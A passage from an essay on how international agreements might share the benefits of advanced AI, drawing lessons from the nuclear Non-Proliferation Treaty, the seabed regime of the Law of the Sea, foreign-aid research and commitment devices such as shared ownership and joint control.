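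Members without nuclear weapons also complain about Article IV. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of technology that could help make a bomb. In 2008 they exempted India from some of their rules. India could then buy reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its bombs, although other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get such benefits.

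The treaty shows that mutual interest can hold an agreement together for more than half a century. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, whether or not the five disarm. This also explains why Article VI is so weak, since countries that want the five to disarm could threaten to leave, but leaving would endanger them too. Under an AI agreement, poorer countries could likewise obey the safety rules for their own protection while the benefits they were promised shrank.

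### Sharing the seabed

Developing countries won much more generous terms in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Part XI declared the seabed beyond national waters, and its minerals, "the common heritage of mankind". A company that wanted to mine there had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The new International Seabed Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining business, and let the company mine the other.

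If the Enterprise couldn't buy the equipment and expertise it needed on the open market, companies that won mining contracts had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Member states had to help finance its first mine. Part XI also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and required the Authority to share its income equitably, with particular regard for developing countries.

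The United States voted against the convention, and the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign it. The scheme could not work without rich countries, because most of the companies that could have done the mining came from them. When the convention reached the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all had come from developing countries.

A 1994 agreement removed the forced sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures and let small groups of importing or investing countries block decisions in the Authority's council. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom joined within a few years. The United States still hasn't joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

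Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage and the reserved sites. Nauru, a Pacific island state, has sponsored exploration of one such site, though a Canadian firm owns the company doing the work. By the end of 2025 nobody had begun commercial mining, so there was no mining income to share.

The 1982 terms were much closer to a claim of justice than the nuclear treaty was, but they didn't last as well. Rawls's theory can explain why. In his account, an agreement is stable for the right reasons only if the parties accept its principles, and the rich states never accepted those of the 1982 terms. Writing a moral principle into a treaty doesn't make the parties believe it, so negotiators who want strong sharing terms for AI have to persuade those who hold the technology or put them at a disadvantage if they stay out.

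### How AI differs

Both treaties dealt with technologies that changed slowly. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally review it every five years. If AI computing capacity keeps multiplying by 3.3 a year, it will grow about 390-fold between reviews. The Law of the Sea took twelve years to come into force. If an AI agreement took that long, a promise of a fixed sum or a particular model would be out of date long before it took effect, whereas a promised share of profits would grow with the industry.

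A lead in AI may also keep growing. Once two countries can destroy each other, extra warheads change little between them, and this helped keep the nuclear order fairly stable. If AI helps those in the lead build better AI, their reasons for staying in an agreement could disappear within a few years.

Companies own most advanced AI, so a government that signed an AI treaty would also need laws that made its companies comply. This makes seabed mining a closer comparison than nuclear weapons, which governments own. American objections to Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention focused partly on the forced sale of private companies' technology. AI companies are richer than the mining companies of 1982 and could lobby harder.

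Cheating is also harder to detect. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count missile silos, but if someone copies a model, nothing goes missing. Promises to share are easier to check than promises of restraint. A country knows whether its payment has arrived or its hospitals can use a service, but it may not know whether the holder is keeping a much better model for itself.

AI is easier to share than seabed minerals because many countries can use the same medical model at once, while a tonne of nickel can go to only one buyer. Rich states might therefore object less to sharing such a model.

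### Does a donor's motive affect the results?

An agreement could last for decades and still do little for the countries it was meant to help. Foreign aid provides some evidence on whether the giver's motives matter. *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024) reviews studies that infer these motives from where the money goes. Poorer countries tend to get more aid, but between 1960 and 2013 the poorest fifth of countries never received more than 5.25% of the total in any year. Within countries, richer places often get more than poorer ones.

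Some of the best evidence comes from the United Nations Security Council, where ten countries at a time hold temporary seats and tend to get more aid while their votes are valuable. The timing of a country's term has little to do with its need for aid, which makes it easier to isolate the political motive. One study found that World Bank projects were less likely to get a good evaluation if the country held a seat and was in an economic crisis when it received them. Another found that aid from rich donor countries had a smaller effect on a recipient while it was on the council than at other times.

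Research on Chinese aid has found different results. Chinese projects in the home regions of African leaders did not do measurably less for local economic activity, judging by light visible at night. But Chinese health aid, which recipients can spend as they like, often displaced projects that would have improved children's health, while World Bank aid reduced child mortality. Dreher and colleagues call the direct evidence on motives "mixed" but still think it gives some support to the view that motives matter, because only part of the aid to council members is political and the studies can't separate that part from the rest.

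Kilby (2024), in *Donor motives and aid effectiveness*, gives two reasons why donors' motives could affect how well aid works. Donors who care about development choose countries that need help and have governments willing to use it well. Recipients also form beliefs about why they are getting aid. If a government thinks a donor is paying for its vote, it has little reason to fear losing future aid if it wastes the money. Likewise, a country that received AI services in return for hosting a military base could leave them unused and still expect to keep them.

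Self-interest can also lead a donor to stop aid that works. Many governments hope that aid will reduce migration, but one study of World Bank projects found that a disbursement of $130 million was associated with a 6.5% increase in regular emigration to the average rich country, apparently because better living conditions helped people to leave. A donor that cared only about reducing migration would have a reason to stop a project because it was improving people's lives. A holder of advanced AI might similarly stop training foreign engineers once they were good enough to compete with its own companies.

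In other cases both sides' interests coincide. Heidland, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying mutual interests*, found that donors gain substantially from aid, though how much depends on the type of aid and the recipient. A holder that shares AI for detecting epidemics could help others effectively because it wants the same result they do. Dreher (2025), in *When aid misses the target*, warns that mixing development with commercial and geopolitical aims damages aid's credibility, and proposes narrowing the definition of aid to cover only development.

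Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer sharing technology to sending money, partly because aid comes with conditions and distortions. The aid studies suggest that a holder of advanced AI with the same political motives as aid donors would distort AI sharing in the same way.

### Starting from an unjust agreement

At the end of "The Problem of Global Justice", Thomas Nagel argued that global justice would probably have to begin with unjust institutions. He thought powerful states would create strong international bodies only if these served their interests. Once those bodies exercised real power, the people under them could make demands of them. He had in mind the history of states, where concentrated power came first and demands for legitimacy followed.

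On this view, the United States and China might set up a joint body to prevent AI disasters and give no one else a vote. If the body began making rules for the whole world, France and Niger could demand a say in it. Nagel's theory would support that demand more strongly than it does now, because a body that governed people in their name would owe them a justification.

Rawls similarly hoped that people who first accept toleration as a truce might come to value it for itself, since most of them don't hold a complete moral system that rules this out. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, stresses that Rawls meant the overlapping consensus as an end state to strive for. A modus vivendi could be the first step towards it.

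The nuclear treaty gives this idea limited support. Its members without nuclear weapons have used Article VI to demand more from the five that have them, and in 2000 they obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate all nuclear arsenals, but a quarter of a century later the arsenals remain. Subjects who wanted a say in government could refuse to pay taxes or revolt, but the people of Niger could do neither to an AI body in Washington or Beijing. Nagel's path seems to work only if those left out keep some leverage or enough people in the powerful countries take their side.

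Starting with self-interest might also make people less willing to act from duty. In "The Cost of Price Incentives" (1997), Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported a 1993 survey that asked people in a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when offered yearly compensation. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fines.

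If voters behave in the same way and their government presents AI sharing as a good investment, they may want to stop when the returns fall. But both studies concerned individuals who faced a payment or a fine, not governments negotiating a treaty, so they give reason to worry but don't show that this would happen. Leaders who appealed only to duty might never get a treaty. They could reduce the risk by offering holders something in return while stating in the text that the excluded have a claim to the benefits. Later campaigners could then at least quote the text, as they did with Article VI.

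### Holding a leader to its promise

A holder may lose its sense of duty after its next election. Excluded countries therefore have reason to ask for arrangements that the holder can't easily undo. Such arrangements would also ease the commitment problem.

**Early transfers.** Suppose a country's cooperation is worth 80 to a holder of advanced AI, and the country will cooperate for anything above 50. The holder offers 10 a year for ten years. The country expects the payments to stop after three years, when the holder will no longer need the country's help, so it values the offer at 30 and refuses. A single payment of 60 today would leave both better off than no deal, and would cost the holder less than the 100 it offered.

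Ukraine's experience shows that a country can receive the goods it bargained for and still see the promises that came with them broken. In 1994 it agreed to send the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, although it had never had full control over them, in return for fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom that they would respect its borders. Ukraine received the fuel, but Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

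Early on, a holder could transfer money, computers, trained engineers or copies of models that the recipient can run itself. But in 2027 a country can't receive a share of a fortune that AI may create in 2040, and copies of powerful models may be too dangerous to hand out.

**Shared ownership.** Shares in AI companies can cover that later fortune, because their value rises with the companies' profits. If a fund for the whole world already owned 10% of each leading company, a government that wanted to keep the money at home would have to take the fund's property or block its dividends. That might alarm other investors, who could fear the same treatment. The government could also tax the profits heavily, so the protection is far from complete. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, which shows that assets are exposed when another state controls the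 system that holds them. A world fund would be safer if it received dividends early and invested them in many countries.

Several countries could share control of advanced AI, much as Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together. Their company, Urenco, has plants in all three countries, and a committee of the three governments supervises it by unanimous decision. For AI, each country could have a working copy of the model, and none could cut off a customer without the others' consent. If one government left, the others could keep the service running. The consent rule would need an exception for emergencies, so that any member could briefly stop a dangerous system.

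Spreading control also gives thieves more places to steal from. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked on Urenco's centrifuges for a Dutch subcontractor and took the designs home, where they helped Pakistan build its bomb. Partners in an AI project would have to agree on strict security before sharing any models. The project would also have to start while the leader still needed its partners, because a state strong enough to seize the data centres and the shares would have little reason to agree to an arrangement it could ignore.
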